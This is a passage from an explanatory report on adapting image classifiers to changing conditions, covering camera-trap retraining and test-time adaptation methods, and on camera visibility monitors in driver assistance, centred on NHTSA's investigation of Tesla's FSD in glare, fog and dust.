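|---|---|---|---|
| Real local pictures with correct labels | 66.0 | 71.3 | 53.1 |
| One update with pasted pictures | 79.8 | 74.7 | 66.0 |
| Further updates after background changes | 91.1 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Updates after species changes as well | 91.6 | 88.9 | 76.2 |

Training on real pictures did worst, even with correct labels. Animals appear rarely and irregularly, so some species had too few pictures, whereas the program can paste in as many zebras as needed. The gain of 10 to 12 points from further updates is the best evidence that WildFiT keeps up with changes over time. But in the Serengeti tests, these updates also increased the number of stored backgrounds from 80 to several times as many, and a larger set might have helped even if nothing had changed.

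For the same number of updates, the background trigger was at most 1.5 percentage points more accurate than updating at fixed intervals with the same kind of selected backgrounds. The trigger's main benefit is that the camera needs fewer updates to reach a given accuracy, which saves power.

In a 37-day test at one Serengeti site, WildFiT checked the classifier nearly 1,000 times and updated it seven times. Each update took 2.4 to 5.3 minutes on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer with a graphics processor. The whole run used 11.2 watt-hours, which Rastikerdar and Guan compare to three AA batteries. That averages 13 milliwatts over the 37 days, so they presumably assumed that the computer is off or asleep nearly all the time.

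Because the background changes before the next animal arrives, WildFiT could in principle update the classifier before it makes any errors. The two-day wait loses much of this advantage, since an animal arrived every 22.5 minutes on average at the 37-day site, and about 128 would pass in two days. The wait is acceptable when grass slowly turns brown, but a site where sudden snow is expected would need a shorter wait or stored backgrounds from an earlier winter. The Serengeti has wet and dry seasons but no snow, so these tests don't show how well training on pasted animals prepares a model for snow.

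### Training on the past and testing on the next month

To test whether ordinary retraining keeps up with the seasons, Jeon and colleagues built a benchmark called StreamTrap from the records of their 546 camera traps, each with more than 1,000 usable pictures. After each 30-day interval, a model can be trained on all the labelled pictures so far and must then classify pictures from the next interval.

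This is stricter than mixing a year's pictures and holding some back for testing, because a model tested on the first snow in November may then have trained on other pictures from that week. In StreamTrap, the model has only the pictures from before November, as it would in real use.

Jeon and colleagues started with BioCLIP 2, which was pretrained on a very large collection of biological images and can name more than 800,000 species. They gave it a list of the species expected at each camera and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on each species. If 95 pictures show deer and five show foxes, a model that labels every picture "deer" has an ordinary accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

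They compared ways of training on 20 cameras, chosen to range from very good to poor zero-shot accuracy:

| Model | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, without local training | 75.8% |
| Naive retraining on all past pictures | 53.2% |
| Recommended recipe on all past pictures | 82.2% |
| Recommended recipe with data from all periods | 90.4% |

Naive retraining updated all of the model's parameters with a standard training procedure. Even with every picture labelled and the model retrained each month, accuracy at all 20 cameras was lower than if the model had been left unchanged, by between 0.4 and 54.6 percentage points.

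One reason is that camera traps photograph a few species very often and the rest hardly at all. At an average camera, the two most common species account for about 71% of pictures (some 4,500), while the two rarest have about 49 pictures in total. A model trained on these pictures learns to favour the common species and loses some of its earlier ability to recognise the others. This happened even when Jeon and colleagues trained naively on data from all periods, which removed the gap between past and future. The result was still worse than zero-shot at 214 of the 546 cameras.

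Changes between intervals make this worse. If reindeer arrive in November, a model trained for six months only on local deer and foxes may never predict "reindeer", even though BioCLIP 2 recognised them before that training.

### Why the recipe works better

The recommended recipe combines two existing techniques. Balanced Softmax changes how the model learns from an uneven collection. For a picture of species $y$, the training penalty is

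$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{n_y\,e^{\eta_y}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{\eta_c}}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training pictures of species $c$ and $\eta_c$ is the model's raw score for it. Suppose the training set has 900 deer and 100 reindeer, and a blurred outline fits both equally well. Ordinary training raises the score for deer until the model is 90% sure of it. With Balanced Softmax, the counts already supply the 90% during training, so the raw scores can stay equal. In use, the program drops the counts and the model treats the two species as equally likely.

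This helps when next month's mix of species is unknown. It can reduce accuracy somewhat when deer remain nine times as common, but balanced accuracy hardly reflects that loss. An operator who cares about the total number of correct labels may therefore gain less than StreamTrap suggests.

The other technique, LoRA, limits how much of the model can change. It keeps each original matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction:

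$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with a shared dimension of eight. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024, they contain 16,384 numbers in total, compared with about a million in the full matrix. The model can learn local details with fewer changes to what it has already learned.

Neither technique helped much alone. In a separate comparison on 20 cameras with data from all periods, standard training scored 85.9%, Balanced Softmax alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two together 90.3%. These figures also help explain why naive retraining did poorly in the monthly test, where it had only past data and scored 53.2%, about 33 points lower than with data from all periods. The combined recipe lost only about eight points. The two groups of cameras may differ, so this comparison is rough, but the recipe seems to protect a model from gaps in its training data as well as from imbalance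 between species.

At five of the 20 cameras, the recipe still did worse than zero-shot, and four of these were among the six where zero-shot had done best. At the eight cameras where zero-shot accuracy was below 71%, the recipe raised accuracy by 16 points on average. Operators should probably label a sample of their own pictures first, and spend their effort on cameras where the original model does badly.

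With data from all periods, the recipe beat zero-shot at 474 of the 546 cameras. Many of its failures were small, and blurred or badly exposed pictures seem to explain most of the moderate ones. At six cameras it lost more than 10 points. Jeon and colleagues trace these losses to differences between the training and test pictures, such as mostly day pictures in one set and mostly night pictures in the other, which can occur even when the training record is long.

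They also tested two of their assumptions on ten cameras. When the model had to choose among all 1,096 classes in StreamTrap instead of a local list, zero-shot accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8%, while the model retrained with the recipe scored 76.7%. Local training is much more valuable when nobody knows which species to expect. Adding rare species to the test lowered every model's score, and the model trained on all periods fell to 66.8%, below the zero-shot score of 73.1%. This is a serious drawback for biologists who set up cameras to find rare animals.

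### Using an older model again

Because seasons recur, a model saved after last winter may work better in December than one updated in November. To measure the possible gain, Jeon and colleagues tested every saved model on the next interval and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing models this way raised the recipe's accuracy at another 50 cameras from 79.8% to 86.1%, close to the 87.0% achieved with data from all periods.

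This method can't be used in practice, because choosing the model requires correct labels for pictures the camera hasn't taken yet. It also exaggerates the gain. If 12 models are each right 80% of the time, their scores on 50 pictures will still differ by chance. If their errors were unrelated, the best model would look about nine points better than it is. Models from the same camera tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller.

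Two other corrections also had settings chosen using future labels. Raising the scores of species that were absent or rare in recent pictures gave 83.7%, and averaging the parameters of the retrained and original models gave 83.2%. The operator could instead choose these settings using data from past years, or load last December's model in December. Jeon and colleagues leave such practical rules to future work.

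### Choosing when to update

Updating a model every month requires labelling pictures every month, and some updates make the model worse. Jeon and colleagues tested whether a simple signal could show when to skip an update. They used 80 cameras and chose equal numbers of cases where updating had helped and where it had hurt.

One signal for deciding whether to update the model was its average confidence on the new pictures, with an update if confidence was low. The other was the distance between the network's features for the new pictures and those for earlier labelled pictures, with an update if the distance was large. Each signal led to the right choice only 47 to 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

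| Rule | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 77.4% |
| Confidence | 75.9% |
| Distance between features | 76.4% |
| Perfect choice | 87.8% |

Jeon and colleagues reported that perfect choices about when to update beat the simple rules by 11.34%. Updating when it was better to skip reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 65.3%, and skipping when it was better to update left it at 64.6% instead of 89.6%.

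The signals may have failed because they measure whether this month's pictures are unusual, while the value of an update depends on whether those pictures resemble next month's. The last snowy pictures of March may score as very unusual but be useless for preparing the model for April. A rule based on the calendar could help by taking the coming month into account, but the test did not include one.

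Always updating would have averaged about 77.5% in these cases, slightly more than following either signal. For now, an operator who can obtain the labels may as well update every month with the recipe, keep the old models and check each new model on labelled pictures from the same season in an earlier year.

### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation avoids labels altogether by adjusting the model with each batch of incoming pictures. Many methods train the model to be more certain of its own answers. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

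$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to label $c$. If the model gives "fox" 60% and "empty" 40%, the entropy is 0.67. A small change in its parameters that moves the answer towards 90% and 10% lowers the entropy to 0.33. When most answers are right, such changes can fit the model to darker or noisier pictures. When the answer is wrong, the model becomes more certain of a mistake.

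Over time these mistakes can build up until the model gives the same few answers to every picture, a failure known as model collapse. A simple precaution is to restore the original parameters at regular intervals, for instance after every 1,000 batches. This removes the accumulated errors but also everything useful the model has learned from adapting, so accuracy drops after each reset.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model only when it seems close to collapse. For each batch, their algorithm averages the raw scores, turns the averages into probabilities $\hat p_c$ and computes

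$$C_t = \sum_c \hat p_c \ln \hat p_c$$

With four possible labels, $C_t$ is −1.39 if the average answer is spread evenly and −0.17 if one label gets 97% and the others 1% each. A higher value means that the answers are more concentrated. The algorithm also keeps a running average, $\bar C_t$, and starts a reset when $C_t$ exceeds its previous value. It then restores a share of the network's layers to their original state:

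$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(C_t - \bar C_{t-1})$$

Here $r_0$ is the smallest share of layers the algorithm resets, and $\lambda_r$ sets how quickly the share grows as the answers become more concentrated. Damage from wrong answers tends to start near the output, so the algorithm resets the last layers first. If a network has 15 layers and $r_t$ is 0.5, it resets the last eight.

To recover some of what the reset erased, the algorithm adds a second term to the training penalty:

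$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_u + \lambda_F \sum_i \bar F_i\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_u$ is the loss from training without labels, $\theta_i$ is a parameter and $\bar\theta_i$ is its average over earlier periods. $\bar F_i$ estimates how important that parameter was to the model's answers, and $\lambda_F$ sets the strength of the whole term. The term therefore pulls the most important parameters back towards their earlier values. This pull strengthens when the adapted and original models disagree on more pictures.

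Lim and colleagues report a 44.12% improvement over the best earlier method on the hardest of their slowly changing sequences of artificially corrupted photographs. The size of $C_t$ also correlated strongly with accuracy there (0.88).

This signal would be harder to use with a camera trap. On a quiet night every picture may really be empty, and the correct answers are then as concentrated as those of a collapsed model. The same happens when a single herd passes the camera all day. The algorithm could then erase useful adaptation just because the animals have changed. An operator would need to test it on real sequences from the camera, in their original order.

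### When night returns

A model that adapts to darkness may lose that adaptation during the day and have to relearn it the next evening. Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for this in *SloMo-Fast*. They argue that Lim and colleagues' resets are harmful when conditions recur, because each reset discards knowledge the model will need again. The criticism seems a little too strong, since Lim and colleagues' algorithm keeps some layers and tries to recover important parameters, but the algorithm can't guarantee that the previous night's adaptation survives.

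SloMo-Fast uses three copies of the network. A student learns from each batch, guided by two teachers. The fast teacher is a running average of the student:

$$\theta_{\text{fast}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fast}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.999, for example, the teacher's original parameters still have a weight of 37% after 1,000 batches and less than 1% after 5,000. The slow teacher, which retains knowledge for longer, learns from a typical set of features for each class. The program builds these sets from pictures that the fast teacher has classified confidently. The final answer combines the student's scores with those of the slow teacher.

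Iftee and colleagues tested the method on conditions that return in cycles and in ten other settings. Its average error rate was 34.7%, at least 1.5% better than the other methods they compared. That is a modest gain for maintaining three networks instead of one, which a small camera may not have the computing power to do. If the fast teacher makes confident errors in the dark, the slow teacher will also preserve the wrong features.

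Neither group tested its method on a fixed camera through real days and nights. Their cycles use altered photographs and image collections in different styles. In one test, Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four corruptions 20 times, choosing corruptions that reduced the original model's accuracy to below 10%. This is a severe test of collapse, but it omits the changes in which objects appear, and how often, that occur on an ordinary night.

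Unlike in these benchmarks, the operator of a fixed camera knows when each condition will return. The program could save the day-adapted parameters at sunset, load those from the previous night, and do the reverse in the morning. ReservoirTTA, an earlier method, keeps separate models for recurring conditions. Iftee and colleagues object that the number of models can grow without limit, but that would hardly be a problem with only day and night to store. Errors could still build up within each set of parameters, so the program would need to check both sets against labelled pictures from time to time.

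Test-time adaptation can't prepare a model for its first night or first snowfall, because the model has to classify the first batch of pictures before it can adapt to them. At a quiet camera trap, a batch of 50 pictures takes about a week to arrive, so a short spell of snow could be over before the model first adapts.

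## Visibility warnings in driver assistance

Many cars now use cameras to steer, brake and accelerate while a person supervises. When sun or fog degrades the camera's view, a visibility monitor has to detect the problem and warn the driver early enough for them to take over. A camera trap's operator can wait a week for an alarm, but a driver has only seconds to respond and has to be looking at the road to use them.

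### How far a car travels during a takeover

At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres a second. If the driver takes a time $t$ to look up, understand the situation and brake, and the car then slows at a rate $a$, the total distance from the warning to a standstill is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed. The table assumes firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared.

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver brakes | Distance to a standstill |
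|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 56 m | 111 m |
| 5 seconds | 139 m | 194 m |
| 10 seconds | 278 m | 333 m |

Two seconds is plausible for someone already watching the road, but a driver reading a message may need much longer. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that let the driver look away on motorways, generally gives the driver ten seconds to respond before the car begins an emergency stop. Systems that require constant supervision don't allow this time, because the driver is supposed to be ready at all times.

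The monitor has to detect glare or fog directly, because a blinded camera may never show the obstacle. Any time spent confirming the detection reduces the lead time. If the monitor checks the view once a second and wrongly reports a degraded view in one check out of 10,000, it gives a false warning about every 2.8 hours of driving. Requiring three bad checks in a row would remove some of these false warnings, but the car would travel another 56 metres before a genuine warning. A reflection that lasts several seconds would still trigger a false warning.

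### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The best-documented dispute about such a monitor concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can steer a car through most of a journey but requires the driver to supervise. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) states that the system might not react properly to sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

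On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. The analysis covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, partly because of newer model years. The stated problem had also narrowed to an alleged failure of the "degradation detection system", the part of FSD that should detect poor visibility and warn the driver (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

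Tesla introduced that system in mid-2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. If this account is right, drivers got practically no advance warning. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

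Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that a preliminary evaluation looks into whether there is a potential defect, and that an upgrade to an engineering analysis means the agency has enough information to suggest the problem may be real and significant. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes an engineering analysis as often the final step before a recall, but the analysis is not itself a finding that the product is defective.

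The nine crashes can't be used to estimate how often the monitor fails, because the list leaves out any drivers who were warned in time and didn't crash. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. Estimating a crash rate also requires the distance driven with FSD switched on, ideally in poor visibility. The agency has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a total that combines clear and foggy days would be little help in estimating the crash rate in fog.

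### Tesla's account

Visibility warnings are meant for drivers who have stopped paying attention, or who can see the road well enough and don't realise that the cameras can't. Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, as KQED reported when the investigation opened. By that reasoning, a late alert doesn't cause a crash, because the driver should have been watching the road anyway. This is a reasonable account of who is responsible, but NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in.

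Tesla has also updated the monitor. It began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. NHTSA did not say how it would have affected each crash. An alert two seconds earlier might have prevented a crash or only reduced the speed of impact. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

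According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If this means that the software uses the sensor's raw values, before the usual processing turns them into a picture, it could well recover detail that the processing discards. It could not recover detail from pixels that the sun has driven to their maximum value, and it would do little about thick fog, which scatters the light from an object before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for tests of detection distance with the sun in view, which would show how much the change helps.

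The family of the woman killed in the first crash sued Tesla and the driver. They settled on undisclosed terms, according to the Chinese technology news article *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (IT之家, June 2026). In response to the federal investigation, Tesla said it had updated its camera hardware and improved the software.

### What the regulator asked for in July 2026

The July letter contains 24 requests, and one of them divides a warning into almost the same stages as the timeline at the beginning of this report. For each kind of poor visibility that makes FSD hand over control, NHTSA wants to know:

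- the time from when an obscured area first comes into view until the system recognises it
- the time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- the time from first detection until the driver receives an alert
- the time from the alert until the system disengages

The first of these is the detection delay. Suppose it lasts two seconds, the alert follows a second later and the driver needs four more seconds to take over. At 100 km/h, the car travels 194 metres after the view first degrades before anyone brakes. For the crashes, NHTSA asked for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and the speed at impact. These figures would show whether a driver who reacted at once could have avoided the collision.

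NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requested any studies of the effect on drivers. A quieter alert makes sense if most alerts are needless, because drivers learn to ignore a chime that sounds on every sunny evening. But a driver looking at a phone can hear a chime and may not see a yellow symbol, so the change probably helps attentive drivers and leaves inattentive ones worse off.

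In the letter, NHTSA also asked how Tesla reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility after April 2023, and whether the system missed more real hazards as a result. For two versions of the visibility monitor, it requested the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, the alarm threshold, and the number of training examples that showed fog, glare or dust. With those numbers, an outsider could judge whether the warnings came late because the monitor could not recognise glare or because Tesla had set the threshold high to avoid annoying people. Tesla could change the threshold quickly, but a monitor trained on too few examples of fog would need new training data.

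Drivers' expectations matter too. NHTSA asked Tesla whether 15 public claims about FSD were accurate, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he posted in reply to a complaint that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes Musk's claim has less reason to take over when fog appears and will probably take longer to do so.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. Much of its response may not become public, because Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's web page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

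In mid-October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as ongoing. The article mainly covers a crash on 13 October, when a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part, so the crash does not belong with the nine. However, calculations that assume a takeover time of five or ten seconds do not cover a sleeping driver, because the car has to wake the driver first or stop by itself.

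### Glare, fog and dust

Low sun is the most predictable of the three conditions. The regulator's documents don't divide the nine crashes among glare, fog and dust, so we can't tell from them how many might have been prevented with the help of predictions of the sun's position. IT之家 mentions sun glare at the scene of the fatal crash, which KQED places on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, just after 5 pm on 27 November 2023 (the regulator dates it to 28 November). On either date, the formula for solar elevation puts the sun about 2° above a flat horizon in the west-southwest at that time, roughly a quarter of an hour before sunset.

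A car knows its position, its heading and the time, so it can calculate how close the sun is to the centre of the camera's view. If the camera points level, the angle $\gamma$ between its axis and the sun follows from

$$\cos\gamma = \cos h\,\cos(A_{\text{sun}} - A_{\text{car}})$$

where $h$ is the sun's elevation and the two $A$s are compass directions. On that evening, a car heading southwest would have had the sun about 17° to the right of straight ahead, within the view of most forward cameras. A navigation program could mark such stretches before the journey begins and ask the driver to take over several minutes before reaching one.

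Whether the sun dazzles the camera depends on clouds, hills and dirt on the windscreen. A program that relied on geometry alone would give needless warnings on overcast evenings, so it would also need a weather report or a check of the image. A rare unnecessary request to watch the road for five minutes does little harm, though, and the driver of a supervised system is supposed to be watching already.

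Time of day and season only partly predict fog and dust. Fog is more common around dawn and in some months, and dust is more common in dry, windy weather. A forecast may predict fog in a region but not which valley it will settle in. A fog bank or a cloud of dust from a field may begin within a few hundred metres, so the car may have only seconds between detecting it and entering it. If cars further ahead shared reports, the warning could come minutes earlier.

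### Radar, lower speed and refusing to drive

An additional sensor can reduce the need for a warning. Radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves, which pass through fog much better than light does. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it works in darkness, though thick fog scatters the beam. Most other companies developing self-driving cars use both alongside cameras. Waymo's cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. Musk argues that cameras are enough because people drive with eyesight alone. But people also slow down or shade their eyes when they can't see, and the dispute is partly about whether FSD recognises when it should do something similar.

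Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the regulator has asked for the tests and internal messages behind it. The document's contents are not public, so its title alone does not show that Tesla's engineers regretted removing radar. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us* points out that the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow situation. Radar also produces errors, such as reflections that look like obstacles, and the software in a car with both sensors has to select which to rely on when they disagree. In fog, the software could at least give the radar more weight once a visibility monitor has detected that the cameras are impaired. The monitor is therefore still useful in a car with more sensors, and a late detection may be less dangerous there.

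Lower speed helps whatever the sensors, and it needs no action from the driver. Suppose that fog hides everything beyond 100 metres, and that the driver starts to take over only when an obstacle comes into view. Solving the stopping formula for speed gives

$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2V}{a}} - t\right)$$

where $V$ is the visible distance. With the same braking as before, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop in time from 102 km/h. One who needs five seconds can do so only from 58 km/h, and one who needs ten from 34. A car that slows as soon as visibility falls thus gains time even if its warning is imperfect. But it shouldn't brake abruptly, because the driver behind may not see it in the same fog.

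The most cautious response is to restrict where and when a system may operate. Land Line notes that Mercedes' Drive Pilot, which allows the driver to look away from the road, has approval only for certain roads in California and Nevada. Mercedes also restricted the US version to daylight, clear weather and traffic moving at less than 40 miles an hour. This removes many of the dangerous cases, and darkness and low sun are easy to exclude because the car can calculate when they will occur. Fog is harder to exclude because it can appear in the middle of a journey, and the restriction then works only if the system detects the fog and hands control back to the driver. Restrictions also make the product less useful to customers, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep the list of excluded conditions short.

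### Braking for pedestrians at night

Ordinary darkness is mostly outside the Tesla investigation. In the July letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and explains that headlights may clear darkness as wipers may clear rain. However, Yeniçağ reported in October 2026 that Musk had admitted that low-contrast animals, such as small dark ones on grey asphalt, are the greatest obstacle to FSD at night.

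Automatic emergency braking avoids the takeover problem because the car brakes without waiting for the driver. If headlights reveal a pedestrian in dark clothes at 60 metres, a system that responds in half a second can stop in time from 92 km/h, given the braking assumed above. An attentive driver can stop in time from 73 km/h, and a driver who needs five seconds to respond can do so from 38 km/h. The benefit depends on the system detecting the pedestrian as soon as the headlights reveal them.

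A 2024 NHTSA rule requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight, but manufacturers don't have to comply until September 2029. Earlier systems show why the rule covers darkness. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Jessica Cicchino (2022) found that cars with pedestrian braking had about 27% fewer crashes with pedestrians than comparable cars without it, but she found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lights.

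Later night-time tests suggest that results vary considerably between cars. In trials published in January 2025 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit a dummy crossing the road in most of their runs, while a Subaru Forester nearly always stopped. Reflective strips on the dummy's clothing, which help human drivers see pedestrians, did not reliably help the Honda or the Mazda. The Forester detects pedestrians with a pair of cameras, while the other two also have radar. Three cars are too few to compare sensor types, but radar evidently does not guarantee that a car will brake for someone in the dark.
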